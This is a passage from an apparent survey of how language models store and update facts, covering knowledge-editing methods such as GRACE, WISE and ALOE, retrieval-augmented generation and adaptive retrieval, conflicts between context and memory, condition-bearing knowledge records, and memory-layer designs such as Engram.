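That success with rewordings was in a small model, and it did not carry over well to larger ones. When Wang and colleagues made 1,000 GRACE edits to Llama-2-7B, generalisation was only 0.08, although efficacy was 0.93 and locality was perfect. Their own system, WISE, tries to recover generalisation by training the edits into weights again, though into a copy. It duplicates one layer's second matrix *W* and trains all the edits into the duplicate *W*′, which they call the side memory. For an input with activations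 *a*, a router computes

Δ(*x*) = ‖*a*(*W*′ − *W*)‖,

which is how much the layer's output would change if the model used the duplicate. Training pushes Δ up for the edited prompts and down for unrelated text. The threshold is the smallest Δ found among the edits, and any input that exceeds it goes to the side memory.

After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, WISE scored 0.77 for efficacy, 0.72 for generalisation and 1.00 for locality. Without the part of the training that shapes Δ, it scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.72. That part of the training thus lowered efficacy and generalisation by 0.07 each and raised locality by 0.28.

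WISE's condition is less specific than GRACE's. If three edits have Δ values of 14, 22 and 31 (invented figures), WISE uses 14 as the threshold for every input, so one weakly stored edit lowers the threshold for all the others. An input that scores 16 goes to the side memory, but the score doesn't identify which edit it matched. A variant of WISE keeps several side memories and picks the one with the highest Δ. After 3,000 edits its average score was 0.73, compared with 0.82 when the researchers always supplied the correct memory. Choosing among edits gets harder as they accumulate, and *HoReN* (2026) requires any such editor to have a routing rule that can still tell neighbouring edits apart.

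### A gate inside the layer

SERAC, GRACE and WISE all make the selection with machinery that runs alongside the original weights. ALOE, from Li and colleagues, moves it into the layer. Let *W* be the second matrix of one feed-forward layer and *h* the list of activations that *W* receives. ALOE replaces *Wh* with

*F*(*h*) = *Wh* + *U g*(*h*).

*U* has one column per edit, which holds that edit's write. *g*(*h*) is a list of gates, also one per edit. The gate for edit *i* is

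*g*ᵢ(*h*) = φ(αᵢ(*v*ᵢ·*h̄* − τᵢ)),

where *h̄* is *h* scaled to length 1, *v*ᵢ is the edit's address and τᵢ is its threshold. The number αᵢ, which Li and colleagues call a temperature, sets how sharply the gate opens. The function φ is the S-shaped curve σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), with a small adjustment that turns any value below 0.001 into exactly zero.

For illustration, an edit might have a threshold of 0.6 and a temperature of 20. If the original request scores *v*·*h̄* = 0.75, then 20 × (0.75 − 0.6) = 3, and the gate opens to σ(3), or about 0.95. If a reworded question scores 0.3, then 20 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −6, and the gate stays near 0.002. The gate is exactly zero for scores below about 0.25. An ordinary low-rank edit with the same address has no gate, so the reworded question would receive 0.3/0.75, or 40%, of the change that the original request receives. ALOE gives it almost none, which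 is right for a question about the employer but wrong for a rewording, where the engineer wants the edit to apply.

The address therefore has to give rewordings high scores, and Li and colleagues train it to do so. For each edit, the training data include a rewording of the request, an unrelated prompt, and several questions about the same subject that ask for something else. These last are the hardest to exclude because they contain the same name. Two learned matrices, *Q* and *K*, compare a question *x* with the text *t*ᵢ of the request:

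*s*(*x*, *t*ᵢ) = *c* (*Q h*(*x*))·*k*ᵢ,

where *k*ᵢ is *K h*(*t*ᵢ) scaled to length 1 and *c* is a positive constant. Training raises this score for rewordings and lowers it for the rest. Since (*Qh*)·*k* equals *h*·(*Qᵀk*), the whole comparison reduces to a single vector, *v*ᵢ = *c Qᵀk*ᵢ, which the layer can match against its activations directly. The key has to come from the full request. When the researchers built keys without the identity of the subject, 632 edits shared only 179 distinct addresses.

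A model's activations drift once it starts generating text, so an address that works on written prompts may fail during an answer. Li and colleagues have the model generate continuations, record its activations, and then adjust each address until every state that should match scores at least a set margin above every state that should not. In a test on 256 edits, omitting this step lowered efficacy by 55 points.

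Calibration then chooses τ and α so that the gate opens to 0.9 for the lowest-scoring wanted state and stays at zero for the highest-scoring unwanted state. If those two states score 0.71 and 0.25, the threshold is about 0.6 and the temperature about 20, as in the example above. Omitting calibration lowered efficacy by 24.8 points and locality by 96.5 points, which means the edits then act almost everywhere.

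Finally, the procedure fits all the writes together, because gates can overlap. Suppose there are two edits with intended changes *y*₁ and *y*₂, and each request opens its own gate to 0.9 and the other's to 0.1. If each column of *U* held only its own intended change, the first request would receive 0.9*y*₁ + 0.1*y*₂. Solving for both columns at once gives *u*₁ = 1.125*y*₁ − 0.125*y*₂ and *u*₂ = 1.125*y*₂ − 0.125*y*₁, so each request receives exactly its intended change. The actual fit also penalizes large writes on states where no edit should act, and includes a short round of further training on the new answers.

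### Accurate addresses that miss rewordings

Li and colleagues tested ALOE on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks, with 839 to 1,301 edits in the model at once. Across all combinations of model and benchmark, efficacy was 0.955 to 0.999 and locality was 0.981 to 1.000, but generalisation to rewordings was only 0.217 to 0.472. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit, the strongest competing method, answered 80% to 90% of rewordings correctly, but its locality was only 0.33 to 0.58.

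ALOE loses most rewordings at its matching gate. In Llama-3.1-8B with 839 edits, the gate opened to 0.860 on average for original requests but only to 0.057 for rewordings, so most rewordings never receive the stored edit, however good that edit is.

This is surprising, because the learned address did very well when the researchers tested it on its own. On subjects absent from its training, its AUC (the share of comparisons in which a wanted prompt outscored an unwanted one) was 0.998, compared with 0.637 for raw activations. It also picked out the right edit from 16 others about the same subject 86% of the time, compared with 31% for raw activations. But a high AUC requires only that rewordings score above the wrong questions, not that they score above the finished model's threshold, and the test on new subjects did not involve the finished model's gates.

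GRACE is an even clearer case of a boundary that is precise but too small. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited one fact at a time in models that read both images and text. In one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL, GRACE succeeded on 91.2% of the original questions, but on only 0.2% of reworded ones and 0.3% of those that showed a different photograph of the same subject. Its locality was 99.5% or better, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the narrowness of the codebook. GRACE's success rate is near zero on some kinds of rewording but not all. Liu and colleagues made 1,000 GRACE edits in each of three language models, and the success rate on rewordings was 1% or less on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements, 24% to 27% on the question set ZsRE, and 46% to 59% on WikiFactDiff, a set of realistic updates.

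### Why a precise boundary comes out narrow

Part of the explanation is geometric. Suppose a rewording lies 3 units from a GRACE key and a question about the subject's employer lies 2 units away. Any radius that covers the rewording also covers the employer question, so no radius can include the first and exclude the second. The AUC of 0.637 suggests that this happens often, since an unwanted prompt outscores a wanted one in more than a third of comparisons. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the problem arises because a token's representation in a left-to-right model is a poor measure of similarity in meaning. A learned address can move the rewording closer to the key than the employer question. But it learns from a limited set of rewordings, and Li and colleagues report that the gates rarely open for wordings far from those in training.

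ALOE's calibration rule adds to the problem. With the numbers used above, the threshold of 0.6 is 0.11 below the lowest-scoring wanted state and 0.35 above the highest-scoring unwanted one. A new question that scores 0.48, halfway between those two scores, opens the gate to less than 0.1, so the rule treats it as out of scope. This is probably the smaller cause, because calibration reduced generalisation only slightly in the tests. Most of the missed rewordings must have scored low before calibration.

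An engineer can instead choose to let edits apply too widely. Huang and colleagues' editor looks up stored facts by similarity, with a cut-off low enough to keep 98.7% of the correct matches, but that cut-off removed only a third of the spurious ones. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) describes an editor with a gate on the part that spreads an edit to related inputs. With the gate permanently open, edits spread further, but the two scores for leaving other inputs alone fell from 98.16 to 94.98 and from 91.62 to 89.83. Someone who cares more about rewordings might accept these modest losses.

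A precise boundary does not have to be narrow. Liu and colleagues report that SCAN, the editor that matches sets of sparse features, answered between 87% and 98% of CounterFact rewordings correctly after 1,000 edits, with locality above 90%. Comparisons between papers are rough because scoring methods differ widely. One common method feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks its prediction of each next word. Huang and colleagues compared this with letting the model answer freely and having a judge model check the answer and the reasoning. In one setting, WISE scored 99 points lower under the stricter method. Even so, SCAN's results suggest that ALOE's low generalisation comes from the particular addresses it uses, not from using addresses at all.

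### What an engineer can read

The four designs differ in what they let a developer inspect. In SERAC, the edit is a readable sentence, but the boundary of where it applies is in the classifier's weights. In GRACE, the boundary is a distance from a vector, and in WISE it is a single number shared by all the edits. ALOE gives each edit its own threshold and temperature, and a developer can compute the gate for any question before releasing the model. She can also remove an edit by deleting its column, though the other columns include small corrections for it and would need refitting.

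She cannot tell by looking at *v*ᵢ that it stands for "prime minister of X", because it is a list of thousands of numbers. Li and colleagues discard the text of the request, the rewordings and the two matrices that gave the vector its meaning, since the finished model no longer needs them. If she keeps the requests in a separate file, she will have a readable index, but it will not show where each gate opens.

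Training an editor to recognize where an edit applies also doesn't supply the conditions under which the fact is true. After an edit changes an answer from "Y" to "Z", ALOE could learn to keep answering "Y" for 2024 if the engineer included dated questions among the examples that should not trigger the edit. But she would have to think of those questions herself, and the next engineer would have no written exception to read.

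SERAC can at least store the date, since its edits are sentences. Some of the edits in Mitchell and colleagues' fact-checking test state a period. One concerns the American football teams that reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018, and the test counts a nearly identical claim about 1995 to 2017 as out of scope. Even when an edit states its period, a neural network classifier still has to determine whether the edit applies. The classifier was right on 70.6% of closely related out-of-scope claims, compared with 99.3% of unrelated ones.

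## Knowledge kept outside the network in readable records

Suppose an engineer writes "Y was prime minister of country X from March 2023 to June 2026" in a text file, with a link to the election results, instead of changing the model's weights. When a user asks about country X, a search program finds the line and adds it to the model's prompt, so the dates when the fact holds are there in plain text. The engineer can correct a wrong date, or remove the line if its source turns out to be unreliable, without having to find a key, choose a layer or train a gate.

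SERAC also stored its edits as sentences, but only to patch a model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues want the readable store to be the main copy of the knowledge. They point out that people and AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions, such as browsing or running code) keep learning things after a model's training ends. Retraining a model for each new finding would be expensive, and the new model would contain no record of why anyone revised an earlier conclusion.

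Larger models still need an external store of knowledge, at least for obscure facts. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, asked models 14,000 questions about subjects of varying popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model answered 15% correctly, a 20-billion-parameter model 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 19%. A 2.7-billion-parameter model that could read one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph beat GPT-3 on the same questions. These models date from 2022 or earlier, so the exact percentages now matter less than the small model's advantage from retrieval.

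### From index to answer

Researchers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. It usually has four steps:

1. **Index.** A program cuts documents into passages and prepares each one for search. It may list the words in the passage, or use an encoder network to turn the passage into a vector.
2. **Query.** The system puts the user's question into the same form.
3. **Ranking.** It scores the passages against the question and keeps the best few. BM25, a long-established method, scores the words they share and gives rare words more weight. A neural system compares vectors.
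4. **Reading.** The system adds the selected passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer.

The address may therefore be an unreadable vector even though the passage it selects is ordinary text.

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a simpler system, kNN-LM, that skips the reading step and mixes the store's prediction with the model's. They ran a trained language model over a body of text once and saved an entry for every word in it. The key is a hidden state from the last layer, which represents the preceding text, and the value is the word that came next. To predict a new word, the system finds the stored keys nearest to the current hidden state. If *d*ᵢ is the squared distance to neighbour *i*, the memory's probability for a word *y* is

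*p*_memory(*y*) = (sum of exp(−*d*ᵢ) over neighbours whose next word was *y*) / (sum of exp(−*d*ᵢ) over all neighbours),

and the final prediction is

*p*(*y*) = *a* · *p*_memory(*y*) + (1 − *a*) · *p*_model(*y*).

Suppose the system receives the prompt "The prime minister of X is" after the 2026 election, when Z has taken office. The store returns three neighbours: two followed by "Z", at distances 1 and 3, and an older one followed by "Y", at distance 2. Their weights are 0.368, 0.050 and 0.135, so the memory gives "Z" a probability of 0.418/0.553, or about 0.76, and "Y" about 0.24. If the model alone gives "Y" 0.7 and "Z" 0.1, the mixture with *a* = 0.25 is 0.59 for "Y" and 0.26 for "Z", so the system still gives the old name. With *a* = 0.65, the mixture is 0.40 for "Y" and 0.53 for "Z", so the system gives the new name.

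Khandelwal and colleagues found that the best value of *a* was 0.25 when the store held the model's own training text and 0.65 when it held text from a new domain. But *a* is the same for every prompt, so it does not indicate whether a particular fact has changed.

Without further training, the system lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.65 to 16.12 on a Wikipedia benchmark. A model trained on 100 million tokens that could search 3 billion reached 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. An engineer could also swap the store. Giving a Wikipedia-trained model a store of books lowered its perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, though a model trained on books reached 11.89.

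*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining predictions from two internal representations of the same text recovered 55% of the perplexity gain without retrieval. Better perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a system is using particular stored facts. Khandelwal and colleagues' own inspection gives more direct evidence, since the largest improvements typically came on rare patterns, such as names, facts and near-copies of training sentences.

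### Deciding when to look something up

A retrieved passage can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top-ranked paragraph for each question, 17% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 10% changed from right to wrong. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases that improved but only 14% of those that got worse, so most of the harm came from poor search results.

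Their remedy was a rule that retrieved a passage only for less popular subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages had fewer monthly views than a threshold. For other subjects, the model answered from memory. They set a separate threshold for each type of relation, such as a film's director, choosing the value that gave the best accuracy on a development set. The best version, which also let GPT-3 write its own background passage, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best system without the rule.

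This rule is a readable reliability condition because anyone can print the thresholds and dispute them. But it doesn't account for facts that change. A serving prime minister's page gets many views, so the rule would probably leave the July 2026 question to the model's memory, which still holds Y.

More recent systems estimate the model's confidence for each question instead. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 methods using the same 8-billion-parameter model. On the TriviaQA question set, the model scored 63.6% without retrieval and 61.0% when it always retrieved. When it used the best simple uncertainty estimate to decide when to retrieve, it scored 66.2% and retrieved for only 28% of questions. A more elaborate method, DRAGIN, scored 66.6% but needed about four model calls and two retrievals per question. The elaborate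 methods sometimes did better on questions that required several steps, but many of them were close to random at identifying which questions the model could answer without retrieval.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, set a harder test. They argued that a confidence rule should beat a policy that uses the same average number of passages without looking at the question, for example by retrieving one passage for a random half of the questions. They also separated two effects of retrieval. The rescue rate is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong alone but right with retrieval, and the harm rate is the share for which the reverse happens. So

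accuracy with retrieval = accuracy without it + rescue rate − harm rate.

For Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, reading five passages from a large Wikipedia index on TriviaQA, this gives 0.682 + 0.092 − 0.158 = 0.616, so retrieval made the model worse overall. A perfect rule that retrieved only when it helped would have scored 0.682 + 0.092 = 0.774. With a limit of three passages per question on average, the confidence rule beat the best of the simpler policies by only 0.010.

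The results were better when passages were scarce. With an average of half a passage per question, the confidence rule scored higher in all seven main settings, by 0.010 to 0.075. With larger budgets, clear gains appeared only with the Wikipedia index, where passages often made good answers worse. The largest gain was 0.051, for an 8-billion-parameter model. Confidence predicted fairly well which questions needed a first passage, but was barely better than chance at choosing between one and five. The rule also needs a trial answer from memory for every question, which took nearly as long as reading one passage, so it saves time only if most questions then skip retrieval.

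Other researchers train the model to decide for itself when to search. *Search-E1* (2026) describes a predecessor, Search-R1, that searches in the middle of its reasoning and is rewarded during training for a correct final answer. Such agents may search too much. *SAAS* (2026) compares training runs with search switched on and off, identifies questions that the agent can answer without searching, and penalises unnecessary searches. That set of questions changes as the model learns during training. *MetaRAG* (2026) checks at each step whether the model's estimate of its ability to answer matches its decision to search or to answer. These methods are more flexible than a popularity threshold, but they put the condition for consulting the readable store back in the weights, where nobody can read it.

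### When the text and the weights disagree

A correct record in the prompt helps only if the model uses it. A context-memory conflict occurs when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. In earlier experiments on these conflicts, some models kept their learned answers and others followed the prompt. Sun, Bai and Dredze suspected in *Task Matters* (2025) that the task explained much of the difference, because most of the experiments had tested only question answering from a passage.

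They first identified each model's learned answers, keeping only those that it gave consistently across several wordings. For each answer they prepared a passage that supported it, one that plausibly contradicted it and one that implausibly contradicted it. If a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, for example, a plausible contradiction was that Mars's gravity had caused them, and an implausible one was that a dance party had. They then used these passages in five tasks:

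- copy the answer from the passage;
- answer from the passage alone;
- answer from memory and ignore the passage;
- give both the passage's answer and the remembered one;
- answer from two passages that disagree, with no instruction about which source to prefer.

Conflict between the passage and a model's memory had little effect on copying but lowered every model's scores on the other tasks. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a supporting passage. Told to use only its memory, it scored 89.2% with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Under both instructions, the model drew on the source it was supposed to ignore, so a designer can't solve both problems by making it follow retrieved text more closely.

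Repeating a passage also increased the models' reliance on it, about as much as adding an explanation did. In the remaining errors, the models tended to choose whichever answer appeared more often in the prompt. This is a risk for retrieval, since ten web pages may all copy one mistaken report.

Models may also fail to combine a record with stored knowledge that it doesn't contradict. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested models by supplying half of the facts needed to answer a question and leaving them to recall the rest. A simplified example is to state that "Z-man" was born on Earth and ask for the shape of his home planet. On questions about invented organisms, Llama 3.1-70B answered "unknown" 24% of the time with no context, but 63% of the time when given half of the facts. Telling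 it that the context was insufficient and that it should use its own knowledge brought the rate back to 24%. Supplying all the facts brought the rate close to zero. The model could therefore use the facts it was given, but relevant context made it less likely to use its stored knowledge.

Real documents may cause less trouble than these experiments suggest. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that direct conflicts are rare in passages that search systems retrieve, and that artificial datasets exaggerate their effect. But her group also tested models on static, changing and disputed facts, and found that text in the prompt changed answers about static facts more easily than answers about facts that change over time. This is a problem for a dated store, which is most useful for changing facts.

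A model may not use the information in its prompt, so researchers have looked for ways to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's weights. Tighidet, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, on prompts that contradict something the model knows. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which uses the same framework, gives the example of a prompt that states that Paris is the capital of Italy and then repeats the sentence without its last word. If the model answers "Italy", it used the prompt, and if it answers "France", it used its weights. Any other answer leaves the source undefined. The probes predicted the source well from activations in the middle layers, especially those at words for the relation, such as "capital of".

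*LLM Microscope* (2025) uses a score that is closer to the key-value interpretation of feed-forward layers. The score measures how much a feed-forward layer contributed by converting the hidden states before and after it into next-word probabilities. A large contribution suggests that the answer draws on stored knowledge. Either method could warn an engineer that a model answered "Y" from memory despite having the newer record in its prompt, but it can't show which source is right, because a retrieved page may be wrong and the memory correct.

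The usual uncertainty measures may not give that warning. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), they can fail to rise even when the retrieved evidence conflicts with the model's answer.

### A record with its conditions attached

Most retrieval systems store passages as they find them. If an article from 2024 calls Y the prime minister without giving a date, retrieving it only moves the missing condition from the weights to a document. Gao and colleagues therefore propose a fixed format for a unit of knowledge,

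κ = (*c*, *f*, *C*, π, ρ),

where *c* is the content, *f* the form in which it is stored, *C* the conditions under which it holds, π its provenance and ρ its status. The conditions are the claim's validity conditions, plus any dependence on a particular model or tool. Provenance covers the sources, the agent and model that produced the record, the supporting observations and any other records behind it. Status gives the confidence, the validation evidence and the version, and whether the claim is an observation, an inference or a hypothesis.

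Their main example is an agent that shops online. The raw log contains every click and page. Experience is the log read as a series of attempts and results. In this case, the agent submitted a payment, the request timed out, the agent tried again, and the shop recorded two orders. Knowledge is a statement that another agent can use, such as advice to check the order history before retrying a checkout request that timed out after payment. The duplicate order and most of the details below are invented to show what a full record might contain.

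| Field | Checkout advice | Officeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Check the order history before retrying | Y is prime minister of X |
| Form | Text | Database row |
| Conditions | The timeout came after payment was submitted; the shop's order history updates immediately | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Provenance | Logs of three purchases, with the agent and model that made them | Official election results |
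| Status | Candidate; needs testing at other shops | Observed; version 2, which added the end date |

The conditions matter as much as the advice. If the request timed out before the agent submitted payment, there is no order to find and it should try again. If the shop's order history takes ten minutes to update, the agent may find no order, retry and pay twice.

A store that keeps every event separately soon becomes too large to be very useful, so Gao and colleagues want to combine specific records into general ones, a process they call condition-preserving conceptualization. The combined record replaces particular things with categories, such as "shop A" with "online shop", but keeps the roles and the order of the steps. Its conditions include what the cases had in common and any exceptions, and it links to every case. It includes a count of independent sources rather than mentions, and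 remains a candidate until somebody tests it.

If the advice to check the order history worked at shops A and B but failed at shop C, where the history updates slowly, the record should list slow updates as an exception rather than recommend the check at any online shop. Forty supporting log entries from a single test at shop A count as one source. The record only lists the conditions, so before using the advice at shop D, an agent has to check that D is an online shop and that its order history updates promptly.

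Gao and colleagues also express the goal as an optimisation problem. Let *K* be the store, *T* a way of reorganising it, *q* a future question and *X* any supporting material, such as raw observations. A reasoning procedure *R* produces an answer, and *u* scores its correctness, evidence and honesty about its status. The best reorganisation maximises

average of *u*(*R*(*T*(*K*), *X*, *q*)) over future questions − λ |*T*(*K*)|,

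where |*T*(*K*)| is the size of the new store and λ sets the cost of extra size. Without further limits, deleting the exception for shop C could improve this total: the store gets shorter, and the deletion costs nothing unless somebody asks about a shop like C. The formula therefore has a constraint, in the form of five rules that every reorganisation must obey:

1. Each derived record keeps links to its sources.
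2. Copies of one source do not count as extra support.
3. A merge cannot mix incompatible roles, types or units.
4. Conditions, exceptions and status cannot silently disappear.
5. When someone retracts a source, the system flags or revises everything derived from it.

These rules address the objection that merging corrupts records, but they are only a specification. Gao and colleagues do not claim that anyone can optimise the formula directly, and they describe building procedures that obey the rules as an open problem. The fourth rule looks especially hard to automate. A program can check that a condition field isn't empty, but it would have to understand both versions of a sentence to decide whether the shorter one still covers the same exceptions.

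### Records that outlast a model

Organisations often replace an agent within months, but a useful record may need to remain valid for years. An adapter or a set of edited weights fits only the model it was made for, so engineers have to remake it for each new model. They can give a new model the same readable record, provided someone checks which parts still apply. Gao and colleagues distinguish knowledge about the environment, such as how a website is organised, from advice about an old agent, such as which prompt worked best for it. A new agent can use the knowledge about the environment but should test the advice before adopting it. Naming the model and tool in a record's conditions and provenance makes it possible to tell the two apart.

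Gao and colleagues find that current agent memories seldom support this kind of inheritance. Several systems store content in readable form. Mem0 extracts important facts from conversations, A-Mem stores linked notes, Voyager, an agent that explores an open world, saves working programs as reusable skills, and ExpeL writes down lessons from successes and failures. Zep, which keeps a knowledge graph that tracks time, comes closest to recording a validity condition. But Gao and colleagues judge that systems usually keep lessons about strategy as free text without conditions or validation, that few extraction programs record enough provenance, and that most memories belong to a single system. They also cite evidence that agents which repeatedly rewrite their notes lose detail because they favor brevity. These conclusions come from their reading of the literature rather than a measured comparison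 of the systems.

An older objection to storing knowledge explicitly is that people have tried it before. Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, took a very large investment and remained incomplete, and the public database Wikidata depends on continuing work by volunteers. Gao and colleagues reply that programs can now do much of the collecting. One such program, AutoSchemaKG, built graphs with more than 900 million nodes from over 50 million documents. This largely answers the objection about the work of entering facts, but not the one about conditions, since Gao and colleagues also say that automatic extraction rarely records them. A large store can also be incomplete. If it lists only nine of a country's twelve prime ministers, a query that counts them will return nine.

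Withdrawing a record stops future searches from finding the claim, but it doesn't correct answers a model has already given or remove the claim from the model's weights. A citation is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Gao and colleagues note, placing a source in the prompt does not show that the answer depended on it.

The strongest alternative to a store of processed records may be a capable agent that searches the raw logs as needed. Gao and colleagues propose comparing such an agent with one that uses the store, on the same budget and with the same underlying model and logs. The agent without the store would have a search tool and the ability to run code. They expect the store to help with exceptions, with carrying retractions through to the conclusions that depend on them, and with transfer to other models, though not necessarily with accuracy on a single question. Their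 paper does not carry out the comparison.

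## Lookup tables built into the network

An external record can include its dates and source, but the model has to search for it and may not use it once found. Some designers instead build a large lookup table into the network. The network reads from the table at every token and learns during training how to use what it retrieves. The knowledge is still stored in trained parameters, as in an ordinary model. Because the network uses only a few numbered slots at a time, rather than blending many entries as an ordinary feed-forward layer does, an engineer can list the slots used for a given question.

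### A million slots and two thousand comparisons

Comparing a hidden state with a million keys at every token would be very expensive. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, avoided this by building each key from two halves. Suppose the layer has one list of 1,000 half-keys, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and a second list of 1,000, *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on. Slot (*i*, *j*) has the key that joins *a*ᵢ to *b*ⱼ, so 2,000 half-keys give 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, slots. The layer computes a query from the hidden state and cuts it into halves *q*′ and *q*″. The score of a slot is then a sum of two numbers:

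score(*i*, *j*) = *q*′·*a*ᵢ + *q*″·*b*ⱼ.

The layer makes 2,000 comparisons, keeps the best *m* half-keys from each list, and adds the two scores in each of the *m*² possible pairs. The best *m* slots in the whole table must be among those pairs. If *a*ᵢ is not in the top *m* of its list, then at least *m* other half-keys in that list score higher, and pairing each of them with *b*ⱼ gives at least *m* slots that score higher than (*i*, *j*).

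For example, with *m* = 2, the best scores might be 0.9 and 0.4 in the first list and 0.7 and 0.6 in the second. The four sums are 1.6, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.0, and the layer keeps the slots that scored 1.6 and 1.5. It turns those scores into weights of 0.52 and 0.48 and outputs the weighted sum of the two stored values.

*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2025) expands the design to 128 billion memory parameters and reports the clearest gains on factual questions.

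### Training only the slots that new facts use

Because facts share weights, fine-tuning a model on new facts often damages what it already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a model with memory layers, an engineer can freeze everything except the slots that the new facts use. But the model also uses some of those slots to process a lot of ordinary text, and changing them would cause forgetting again.

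Jessy Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, therefore rank the slots by how specific they are to the new data:

score of slot *i* = (share of the new data's lookups that go to *i*) × log((*B* + 1) / (*b*ᵢ + 1)).

Here *B* is the number of batches of ordinary text and *b*ᵢ is the number of those batches that use the slot. In an invented example, one slot receives 2% of the new lookups but appears in 900 of 1,000 ordinary batches, while another receives 0.5% and appears in only 3. The first scores 0.002 and the second 0.028, so the second is the better place to store the new fact. The method trains only the highest-scoring slots.

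After learning new facts, the model lost 11% of its score on Natural Questions, an older set of questions. It lost 71% when the researchers taught the same facts with a LoRA adapter and 89% with full fine-tuning, although the amount of new learning was the same. These results come from question-answering tests, and the method requires a model that already has memory layers. The method also ranks slots entirely by usage, so an engineer can see which slots changed but not what any of them means.

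### Engram and an entity's path through it

In product-key memory, the network computes the query, so nobody can tell which slots a phrase will use without running the network. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a module that takes the address from the words themselves. Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek developed Engram, and DeepSeek has since built it into a public product, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026), the model has 196 billion parameters in its Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network.

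Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, recorded what the tables do in that model when it answers "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?" The model's tokeniser cuts the novel's name into "Pian", "opl" and "ayers". At the last of these, the lookup goes as follows:

1. A fixed list replaces each token with a standard form, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as one token. This reduces the vocabulary from 129,280 tokens to 99,092.
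2. The module takes the short sequences that end at the current token. The original Engram uses two and three tokens, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also uses four. Here they are "opl ayers", "Pian opl ayers" and "The Pian opl ayers".
3. A hash function, which is a fixed piece of arithmetic on the token numbers, turns each sequence into a row number. The module uses eight different hash functions for each length, each with its own table. It therefore fetches 24 rows of 256 numbers and joins them into one vector *e*.
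4. Two trained matrices turn *e* into a key, *k* = *W*_K *e*, and a value, *v* = *W*_V *e*.
5. The module compares the key with the hidden state *h* to get a gate α between 0 and 1, and adds α*v* to the hidden state.

In the original Engram the gate is

α = σ(*h̄*·*k̄* / √*d*),

where *h̄* and *k̄* are the two vectors rescaled so that their entries have an average square of 1, *d* is their length, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that ALOE uses. With *d* = 2,560, a cosine similarity of just 0.05 between the vectors gives σ(2.5), or about 0.93, while −0.05 gives about 0.07. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also takes a square root, keeping the sign, before it applies σ.

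The model has four parallel versions of the hidden state, each with its own gate. Chen and colleagues show one of these gates, which is 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three pieces of "Pianoplayers", from the title of a novel. In a sample of 115 million tokens, the rows for "The" had typically come up about half a million times, and the rows for the novel's name at most 15 times. So the network makes little use of the table at a common word and more at a rare name. The details in those rare rows affect the model's answer. It correctly named Anthony Burgess as the novel's author, but named Ellen Gilchrist when the researchers compressed the tables to about one bit per number.

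### Wording selects the row and context sets the gate

Engram splits the access condition into two parts that an engineer can examine separately. One part is the address, which anyone with the tokeniser and the hash functions can compute from the literal wording before the network runs. Cheng and colleagues used this to store a table of 100 billion parameters in a server's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processors, fetching each row shortly before the network needed it. This slowed the model by at most 2.8%.

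The gate depends on the rest of the text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses the same row for "a good" in "key to a good holiday" and in "there is a good and clear reason", but Chen and colleagues found that the gate was 57 times stronger in the first phrase. They measured its strength by summing its squares over the four parallel hidden states.

Neither part indicates when a fact is true. Questions about country X's prime minister in 2024 and in July 2026 can both contain "minister of X", which selects the same rows. If the year comes earlier in the prompt, attention may already have carried it into the hidden state, and the gate can then shrink the retrieved value. But the gate multiplies the whole value by one number, so it can't turn a value that favours one prime minister into one that favours another, and later layers have to make that correction.

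### What a model loses without its table

Cheng and colleagues tested what Engram contributes by setting its output to zero in a trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original score on factual question sets, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They concluded that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

They also warn that the rest of the network had never worked without the table, which could distort the results. Their training runs suggest that this matters. On TriviaQA, the model with a table scored 50.7, and a 71% loss would leave about 15. A model of the same total size trained without a table scored 48.8, so a network without a table learns nearly as many of these facts and stores them elsewhere.

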